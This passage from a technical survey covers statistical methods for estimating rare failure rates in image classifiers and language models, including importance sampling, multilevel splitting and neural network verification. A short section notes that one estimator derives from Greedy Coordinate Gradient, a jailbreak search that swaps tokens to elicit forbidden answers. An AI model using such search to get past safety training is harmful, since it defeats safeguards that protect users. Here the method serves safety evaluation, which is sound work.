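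on either side of the observed failure rate, where δ is the permitted chance of error. This margin remains valid whenever the tester stops. PRoA certifies the image if the whole interval is within the tolerance and rejects it if the whole interval is above. If neither has happened after 10,000 perturbations, it reports that it cannot decide.

With a 5% tolerance and 99.99% confidence, PRoA certified 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images for an ordinary network under rotations of up to 35 degrees. The same network labelled 76.8% of randomly rotated images correctly. The certified share is lower partly because accuracy is an average over all the rotated images, while certification requires that no more than 5% of an image's rotations fail. PRoA also defines failure strictly, counting a perturbation as a failure if any label's score changes by at least half the original gap between the top two scores. If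 those scores are 0.7 and 0.2, a perturbation that lowers the top score to 0.4 counts as a failure even when no other label scores above 0.3 and the network's answer stays the same.

In one comparison on 500 images, PRoA reached its limit before reaching a decision on 14 of them. It needs fewer perturbations when the case is clearer. For one ImageNet network, it used an average of 2,420 perturbations per image under blur, where most images clearly failed, and 7,930 under changes of brightness and contrast.

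Images with failure rates near the tolerance are the hardest to decide, but strict tolerances also require many perturbations. To certify an image at a 5% tolerance and 99.99% confidence, PRoA needs about 3,800 perturbations even if none is bad, while an exact binomial test with a number of perturbations chosen in advance needs 180. At a 1% tolerance and 99.9% confidence, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an example, PRoA needs about 85,000 and the binomial test about 690. PRoA's limit is 10,000, so it could never certify an image at that level. It needs more perturbations partly because it is free to stop at any time, and partly because its margin formula gives no narrower a margin when bad perturbations are rare.

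### RoMA: assuming a distribution

Another way to reduce the number of tests needed is to record how close the model comes to failing in each one. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) count a failure when a network gives a wrong label a confidence above a threshold, such as 60%. For each perturbed copy of an image, they record the highest confidence given to any wrong label. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed the threshold. For one image, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the estimated failure probability was about 4%.

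The raw values are usually not normally distributed. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, they passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. When the values fail, RoMA rescales them with a power function (the Box-Cox transformation) and tests again. If they still fail, it returns no estimate. With 1,000 perturbations per image, RoMA returned estimates for about 90% of images in one experiment and 82% of queries in another, which varied the size of the perturbations. It returned fewer estimates when the perturbations were very small or very large. In the first experiment, the average failure probability was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. These averages exclude the images for which RoMA returned no estimate, and the network may fail on those images more or less often than on the rest.

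RoMA's normality test uses a sample of 1,000, which can only show that most of the distribution looks normal. The estimate depends on the extreme tail, so the test doesn't guarantee that the scores are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. For example, the values might be normal except on 1 perturbation in 2,000, where a particular pattern of noise makes the network confidently wrong. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 samples contain no such perturbation. If the normal curve then implied a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the true rate would be six times as high. RoMA is therefore least reliable for rare failures, where saving tests would be most useful.

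### Measuring "five nines"

Engineers call a success rate of 99.999% "five nines". In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure very low failure rates in language models with fewer tests. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with names and numbers that vary, so that each template produced about 100,000 questions. For each question, they took the majority vote of several answers.

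Most failures occurred at a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, which the model tended to convert into teaspoons.

One method uses early failures to learn which values to test more often, then gives failures on those values less weight to correct for the extra tests. For example, if a value appears in 2% of questions but in 50% of the tests, each failure with that value counts as 0.04 of a failure. The method also draws some questions uniformly so that the other values still get tested.

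The method needed up to 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling to reach the same interval width. The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with 16 votes per question. With four votes per question on the same template, the method saved almost no tests, because random errors spread the failures over more questions. Most savings were above twofold, but the method also saved almost no tests on another template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time.

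On one template where all three models had failures, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. A normal benchmark would hardly separate these models, and none of them reaches five nines. When a model had no failures in a million draws, Kim and colleagues gave an upper limit of 0.00053%, which would meet that standard. But those draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so they carry less information than a million fresh ones, and the limit is probably too low. The rates also describe majority votes rather than single answers, and each test with 16 votes would normally require 16 runs of the model.

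### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some safety requirements are far stricter than five nines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be about 114 years.

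Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement still requires too much testing. In one program, removing faults lowered the failure probability per input from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the requirement, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing can help when a system receives few inputs in use. A system that received one input a month, and could be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and checking whether each answer is correct can take longer than producing it.

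Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that better statistics cannot make up for too little evidence. Even a long failure-free test combined with a good development record, they argued, justifies only slightly stronger claims. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on such reliable software, for example by adding separate safety mechanisms.

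By 2011, computing had become cheap enough to run very large simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. One example is the grader that wrongly flags 1 output in 1,000. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

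### Using prior evidence

The 95% confidence in the rule of three means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would pass every test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. A Bayesian calculation gives such a probability, but it needs a prior, which describes what the assessor believed about the rate before the tests. With few or no failures, the choice of prior can largely determine the result.

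Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this problem by asking the assessor for only part of a prior. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target g, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is below a required limit p, where p is higher than g, is at least

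θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one by testing. The table shows how many failure-free tests an assessor needs for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, with a target of 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free tests needed |
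|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore eliminate most of the 300,000 tests that the rule of three requires, but with weak evidence the method needs more than 300,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method can make testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulations or from conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Having 90% confidence in the learned parts is harder to justify. The calculation also assumes independent tests, though *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may be correlated.

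Even with strong prior evidence, the aircraft requirement is impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli's example allows about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, and by the rule of three, supporting that rate takes 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours. An assessor already 90% confident that the system was ten times better than required would still need 8.3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 950,000 years. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. One response is to put a system into use gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars that limits exposure at first and increases it as safe operation adds to the evidence.

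## Estimating failures too rare for random tests

If a model fails on one input in a billion, it passes nearly every random test, and each pass adds little information. Two statistical methods need far fewer tests because they run most of them on inputs where failure is more likely, then correct the estimate for this bias. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, while multilevel splitting moves towards failing inputs in stages. Both are easiest to explain for a deterministic model, whose failures depend only on the input.

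### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the chosen weighting, and suppose a tester draws inputs from another distribution, q(x). The failure probability is

Σ p(x) · 1{x fails} = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1{x fails}.

The two sides are equal because the right-hand side only multiplies and divides by q(x). The right-hand side is also an average over draws from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) and each success as zero. The tester can therefore estimate the failure probability by drawing n inputs from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the failures, and dividing by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the failure probability, for any q that can produce every failing input that p can. The method Kim and colleagues used on mathematics questions is an example.

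Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.6 from an image and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. By the formula for flat boundaries, the failure probability is Φ(−6), about one in a billion. A tester who knows where the boundary is can centre the noise on the boundary point nearest the image, so that half the noisy images fail. Each failure then has a weight of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 8% of the failure probability. Plain sampling would need about 150 billion draws for the same precision.

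The best possible q would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to p. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one draw would be enough. But constructing this q requires already knowing the failure probability, so testers try to approximate q instead.

Approximations work badly when inputs have many dimensions, because small mismatches between p and q in each dimension multiply. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for images for this reason. If the tester's noise is 10% too wide in each of 784 pixels, the weights vary so much that a million draws estimate an ordinary average about as precisely as six draws from the correct distribution.

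### Missed failing regions

An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in almost every run. Suppose the same image has a second boundary, 0.5 away, at right angles to the first. The noise crosses it with probability Φ(−5), or about 2.9 in 10 million, so the true failure probability is almost 300 times what the tester calculated from the first boundary. Draws centred on the first boundary are no more likely than ordinary noise to cross the second, so the chance that any of the 1,000 draws does is about 1 in 3,500.

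The tester would therefore almost always report a failure probability of one in a billion, with a standard error of 8%. The standard error is calculated from the weights of the failures the tester found, so it doesn't account for the ones the tester missed. Repeating the procedure would give nearly the same wrong answer. The estimate is unbiased only because, over an extremely large number of runs, a few enormous weights would raise the average to the true value.

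One precaution is to draw some inputs from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues did for 10% to 50% of their draws. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. However, these draws find a missed region only if plain sampling with a tenth of the budget would have found it. In the example, 100 ordinary draws would almost certainly miss the second boundary too.

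Kim and colleagues also checked their 99% confidence intervals against a reference failure rate from a billion simulated draws, and reported only settings where at least 98 of 100 intervals contained it. The savings they report therefore apply to cases where the intervals were known to be reliable. A tester who doesn't already have a good estimate of the failure rate can't make this check.

Cao, Betancourt and colleagues may have found a real case of this problem in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*. They estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from several small language models, using two versions of an importance sampler that moves between inputs by a random walk. They found that both versions underestimated these probabilities on GPT-2, the largest model, and suspect that the walk rarely reached the inputs that produce the rare outputs.

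### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Multilevel splitting needs no guess about where the failures are. It needs only a measure of how close each input comes to failing, such as Webb and colleagues' property function s, which reaches zero when the model fails. Webb and colleagues use a version that chooses its own levels:

1. Draw N inputs from the weighting and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level L at the lowest value of s among the top tenth of the inputs.
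3. Discard the inputs below L, then copy the remaining ones at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy M times by a small random step, cancelling any step that would take s below L or leave the perturbation class.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new inputs, and stop when the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that reached each level:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

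Suppose a tester starts with 10,000 noisy copies of a handwritten 3, and a tenth of them have s of at least −0.8. The tester copies and moves these, and a tenth of the new images reach −0.4. In the next round, a tenth reach −0.1. In the fourth round, 3,400 of the 10,000 images reach zero, meaning the network misreads them. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034%. The procedure also produces thousands of failing images, which developers can examine or use for training.

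Without the random steps, the later rounds would contain only copies of a few early images. The rule for accepting steps, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, keeps the images distributed according to the original weighting, restricted to those above the current level. It accepts every step that meets the two conditions in step 4 if the weights are uniform, but otherwise also rejects some moves towards less probable inputs.

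If no input in the class causes failure, the level can rise forever without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero. Failures may still exist when the method reports zero, but their estimated probability is below that minimum.

### One failure in a billion, in theory

Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁹, and the tester reaches it through nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. If 1,000 independent samples estimate each level, the variance of each estimate, relative to the square of its mean, is

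(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

The relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances. Nine levels give a relative variance of 0.081, so the standard error is √0.081 = 28% of the failure probability. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, plain sampling needs 1/(10⁻⁹ × 0.081), or about 12 billion draws, for the same precision.

Splitting uses only 9,000 samples in this example, but it runs the model many more times than that because each random step requires another run to calculate s. With 1,000 steps per sample, the eight rounds of moves take about eight million runs, still about 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

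The calculation also assumes the samples at each level are independent, but they descend from the same survivors and may still resemble one another after moving. If 1,000 samples in each round after the first carried only as much information as 250 independent ones, the standard error would rise from 28% to about 54%.

A more serious problem occurs if s does not change gradually on the way to every failure. Suppose a network occasionally comes close to classifying a noisy 3 as an 8, but one pattern of noise, present in 1 copy in 100,000, makes it answer 5 with high confidence. If weaker versions of the pattern have no effect on s, the intermediate levels will not steer the sampling towards it. The first 1,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of containing the pattern. If they don't, the later rounds will start from images that look slightly like an 8, and the final estimate might be one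 in a billion when the true rate is at least 10,000 times higher.

The method is unbiased if each round samples perfectly from the inputs above its level and s varies continuously. In practice, the random walks only approximate perfect sampling, so Webb and colleagues could test the method's estimates only in cases where they knew the failure probability or could estimate it by plain sampling.

### Tests on image and collision networks

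The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide from six numbers describing their paths. Other researchers had specified 500 safety properties for it, and formal verification had shown that failures existed for 172 of them. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 steps per sample, and compared the results with those from ten billion plain draws per property.

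Both methods gave zero for all 328 properties without failures. Splitting found failures for all 172 properties that had them, while plain sampling gave zero for eight of these. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling. The two methods agreed closely on the more common failures, but there was no independent estimate for the eight rarest.

Keeping a larger share of the samples at each level should reduce random error. In the example of one failure in a billion, keeping half instead of a tenth would require about 30 levels but lower the standard error to about 17%. But Webb and colleagues found that keeping a quarter or half introduced bias for rarer failures, so they kept a tenth.

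Images needed more steps per sample. For handwritten digits, 250 gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many pixel values, needed more than the digits did. On a network with about two million parameters, the method's estimates also agreed with those from plain sampling, using only 300 samples per level. This comparison was possible only for perturbations large enough to make failures fairly common.

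They also used the method to measure the effects of robustness training. They trained a digit network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images as training progressed. Failures under changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but failures under changes of up to 0.3 became more common after about 20 passes through the training data.

In that experiment, the minimum probability was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Plain random sampling could not check an estimate near that value. Such estimates can still be used to compare how far failures lie from the original input in different networks, but they are weak evidence of actual failure rates.

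### Rare outputs from small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods in a setting simple enough to check. They gave a language model a string of random tokens, which are words or parts of words. They made the model deterministic by always taking its most likely next token, and counted a failure when that token was a particular target.

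The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, Python code ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, the experiments used 256 targets with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, found by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

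Each method had a budget equivalent to about 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that many plain random samples, the expected number of hits is 0.66 for a target with probability 10⁻⁵. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, the chance of at least one hit is about 1 in 15,000.

Two of the methods are importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each token, at each position in the input, would raise the model's score for the target. It makes tokens with higher estimates more common by multiplying each token's original probability by e^(estimate/T), where T controls the strength of the change. For example, if a token has an original probability of 1% and an estimate of 3, and all others have an estimate of 0, then with T = 1 its new probability is about 17% after normalisation. Each time the token appears, it contributes a factor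 of 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06, to the sample's weight.

ITGIS chooses each token separately, so it can miss combinations. If the target scores highly only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token looks helpful. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead uses the target's score for the whole input, M(x), and samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(M(x)/T).

It does so with a random walk that changes one token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements. The walk does not give the constant that makes the probabilities in q add up to 1, but the same samples can be used to estimate it, because the average of p(x)/q(x) over draws from q equals 1.

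### Extrapolating from internal activations

The other two methods can give an estimate above zero without finding any input that produces the target. They record the model's activations (its internal values) on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate to rarer cases.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simpler of the two methods, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It fits a normal distribution to this gap and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. Like RoMA, it is least reliable in the far tail.

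Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations from which the model calculates its final scores. It splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target output and one containing everything else. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample, so 60,000 samples give 3.6 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target.

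For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 30,000 inputs. The samples will probably include a few inputs with each unusual value but none with both. QLD would estimate a probability of about one in 900 million. This is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If the two unusual values always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 30,000.

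### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore first converted each estimate x to ax^c + b, fitting a, b and c to the true probabilities of other targets.

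Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than using the best single estimate for every target, which is roughly what plain sampling would achieve after the conversion. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, suggests that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot take into account. The results also varied considerably between input distributions.

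The conversion makes this ranking less useful to someone who needs an actual estimate. A method whose estimates were always 100 times too low could score perfectly after the conversion, because the fit would multiply them by 100. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that someone estimating an unknown probability would have no true values to use in the fit.

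Parulekar and Liu tested the methods on the same models and distributions, using a loss that remains finite when the estimate is zero. ITGIS and MHIS frequently returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate. They also introduced a form of multilevel splitting that searches among activations instead of texts. It had a lower loss than QLD on all three models when they penalised tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally, but QLD did better when they penalised underestimates more heavily. A safety assessor might therefore prefer QLD even though its estimates are less accurate.

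The splitting method also has a weakness, since it may find activations that no actual text can produce. The true probabilities are uncertain too. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%, so small differences between methods on the rarest targets mean little.

### Turning a search into an estimate

MHIS is based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. The program replaces tokens one at a time to make a forbidden answer more likely. Wu and Hilton turned this replacement rule into the steps of a random walk whose long-run distribution is known.

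Any random search for failures can become an estimator in a similar way if the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x) for each failure it finds. Suppose a failing prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹² in ordinary use, and a search returns it in 2% of runs. Each time the search returns the prompt, the tester counts it as 10⁻¹²/0.02 = 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Over many runs, these weights average to the prompt's probability in ordinary use, and the other failing prompts that the search can return add theirs in the same way.

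Usually, q is hard to calculate. A search may reach the same prompt by many routes, and q is the total probability of all of them. A human red-teamer can't say how likely they were to think of a particular prompt. Without q, a tester can still add up the ordinary probabilities of the distinct failures found, but this gives only a lower limit on the failure probability. If a search always returns the same failing prompt, that limit is just the prompt's ordinary probability.

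The tester also needs p. When tokens are independent, p is the product of their probabilities, but nobody has a formula for the probability of the prompts that real users write. ARC suggests using the output distribution of another language model, which assigns a probability to every text it can generate.

### Beyond independent tokens and single-token outputs

Wu and Hilton's experiments have two main limits. They draw the tokens in each prompt independently, although tokens in real prompts depend on each other. They also test for a single output token, but most worrying behaviour takes more than one, and a simple filter could block a single dangerous token. Parulekar and Liu kept both limits so that they could compare their results with the earlier ones.

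ARC continues to work on methods that need no failing examples, partly because finding one can be computationally infeasible, for example when the model computes a cryptographic hash. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. The method's advantage over plain sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. However, the networks studied have random weights and normally distributed inputs, so the results do not show that the method works on trained language models.

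Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability that the model samples a rare answer. Examples include *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) relaxed both limits. Its method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second language model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The tokens are not independent, because they all depend on the same 200 numbers. Multilevel splitting can take small steps in these numbers, which would be difficult in text. Failure is defined on the whole answer, for instance as reaching 20,000 tokens.

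For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, RareTrap set levels at answer lengths of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens before reaching 20,000. It estimated a failure probability of 0.034% from 3,700 model calls. In the ideal case, the standard error of this estimate would be about 17% of its value, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 calls to match that. The real error is probably larger because many of the prompts are closely related. RareTrap makes only nine new prompts from each survivor at each level.

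In all four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the plain-sampling 95% interval. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures, and they warn that ties, such as many answers of the same length, can bias the estimates.

The estimates depend heavily on how RareTrap builds the prompts. The table gives the estimated chance that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens when RareTrap builds prompts from the tested model's own vocabulary and when it uses the vocabulary of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

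| Model tested | Own vocabulary | Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Neither vocabulary gives consistently higher rates. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled comparisons under a chosen distribution, not estimates of how often the failures occur in real use. The prompts are token strings that few users would write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first-round prompts for Sonnet 4.6. For Nemotron, changing the vocabulary changed the estimate by a factor of almost sixty, far more than the sampling error, so a more precise estimate under either distribution would do little to establish the rate for real users.

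## Bounding the worst case by search and by proof

Nobody can test every perturbation of an image, so testers usually place the worst-case error between two bounds. A search for perturbations that cause failure gives a lower bound, because every image it breaks counts towards the error and the search may miss others. A proof that no perturbation in the class causes failure gives an upper bound, because only images without such a proof can fail. Wang and colleagues reverse the bounds because they measure robustness instead of error.

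The table shows invented results for 1,000 images.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misread without any perturbation | 60 |
| Broken by search | 240 |
| Proved safe | 620 |
| Undecided | 80 |

The worst-case error on these images is at least 30% and at most 38%. Readers would infer that 70% of the images are safe from the search result alone, or 62% from the proofs alone. More computing time can narrow the range by settling some of the 80 undecided images. If the claim also covers new images, sampling error widens the range to about 27% to 41%.

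VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a CIFAR-10 network under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The network classified 83.5% of the unperturbed images correctly. The verifier proved 66.0% safe and ran out of time on 6.6%, after 1,000 seconds each. It therefore found changes that caused misclassification for the other 10.9%. Adding the 16.5% that were misclassified without any change gives a worst-case error of at least 27.4%, and at most 34.0% if all the timed-out images are also vulnerable. For a wider version of the network, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, and the same calculation gives 25.4% to 39.7%. The first range lies inside the second, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

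### Searching with gradients

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which Ford and colleagues used to look for nearby failures. It starts from a random point in the ball around an image. It chooses each step using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. After every step, it brings any pixel that has left the ball back inside. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a system for automated robustness testing, uses 100 steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255.

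A search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even when a failure exists elsewhere in the ball. Testers therefore restart it from other random points. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, the designers ran 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each and removed the images where the search found a failure.

### When the search is too weak

A weak search misses failures, which makes the network look safer than it is. The search may use too few steps or restarts, or it may be hampered by gradient masking, in which the gradient gives no useful direction even though failures are close.

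Masking can occur without any change in the network's answers. The digit reader in an earlier example gave an image of a 3 a score of 6.1 for "3" and 4.9 for "8". Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every image's label unchanged, so the worst-case error is also unchanged. But the two scores now differ by 120, and the probability of "8" is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the other wrong labels score no higher than "8", the gradient of the loss is also zero and the search can't move from its starting point. A search that used the difference between the scores instead of the loss would still work.

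Several checks can expose a weak search:

- Compare it with a search that uses only the network's outputs. This second search has less information, so if it finds more failures, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* makes a comparison of this kind before its main tests, and also checks for masked gradients.
- Increase the number of steps and restarts. If the search keeps finding many more failures, it had not finished.
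- Enlarge the ball until failure is certain. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every digit contains the grey image mentioned earlier, and the network can give that image only one label. With ten equally common digits, it must fail on at least 90% of images, so a search that breaks fewer is missing some.
- Test it on networks with known failures.

SoundnessBench, a test in VNN-COMP, has 60 cases, some with built-in failures designed to be hard for gradient searches to find. A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, relied on projected gradient descent and found none of these failures, while the best tool found failures in 45 cases. On two ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, however, SuperSimple found all 33 failures that the best tool found. Gradient search can therefore miss every failure, but results on failures designed to escape it are weak evidence of how often this happens with ordinary networks.

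### Results on standard image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four search methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each dataset and type of perturbation.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, clean accuracy |
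|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These accuracies come from searches, so the worst-case error of the first network is at least 24.7%. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

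Networks trained for provable robustness have much lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include two CIFAR-10 networks trained by a leading method of this kind and tested at the same limit of 8/255. The better one has a clean accuracy of 57.2%. The verifier proved 35.5% of images safe and timed out on 1.3%, so the worst-case error is between 63.2% and 64.5%. The leaderboard's best network probably has a much lower worst-case error, but AutoAttack provides no upper bound on it.

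### Proof by propagating bounds

A verifier calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take when the input varies within the ball. It works layer by layer until it reaches the margin, the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero for every rival, no perturbation in the ball can change the answer.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives each value a separate interval and ignores how the values depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer, so in a deep network the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

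Stronger verifiers bound each value with linear functions of the input, which give exactly zero in this example. They still lose precision at each ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input z can be between −1 and 3, the tightest linear upper bound on its output is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, the bound is 0.75, but the true output is 0.

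A verifier can remove this error by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 30 ReLUs can produce about a billion. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the exact distance to the nearest failure in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

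### What the competitions show about scale

The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a failure. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

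These totals don't show what share of real networks a verifier could handle, because the designers chose the cases, and some of them removed cases that were too easy. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 proofs for the largest network, an ImageNet classifier called VGGNet-16 with 138 million parameters, though some of these proofs allowed only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers with no more than 76,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by up to 1/255, it completed 123 of 200 proofs within the limit of 100 seconds each.

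Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of these cases. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find failures, so they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. Across the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid example of failure. They eventually want verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

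No benchmark involved verifying a large language model. The closest was safeNLP, where a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings' lists. The verifiers then had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them it found a point with the wrong label. A successful proof covers only the small classifier, and it doesn't apply to a new rewording that falls outside the box. A point with the wrong label may not correspond to any actual sentence.

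### PROVEN: from bounds on scores to bounds on probability

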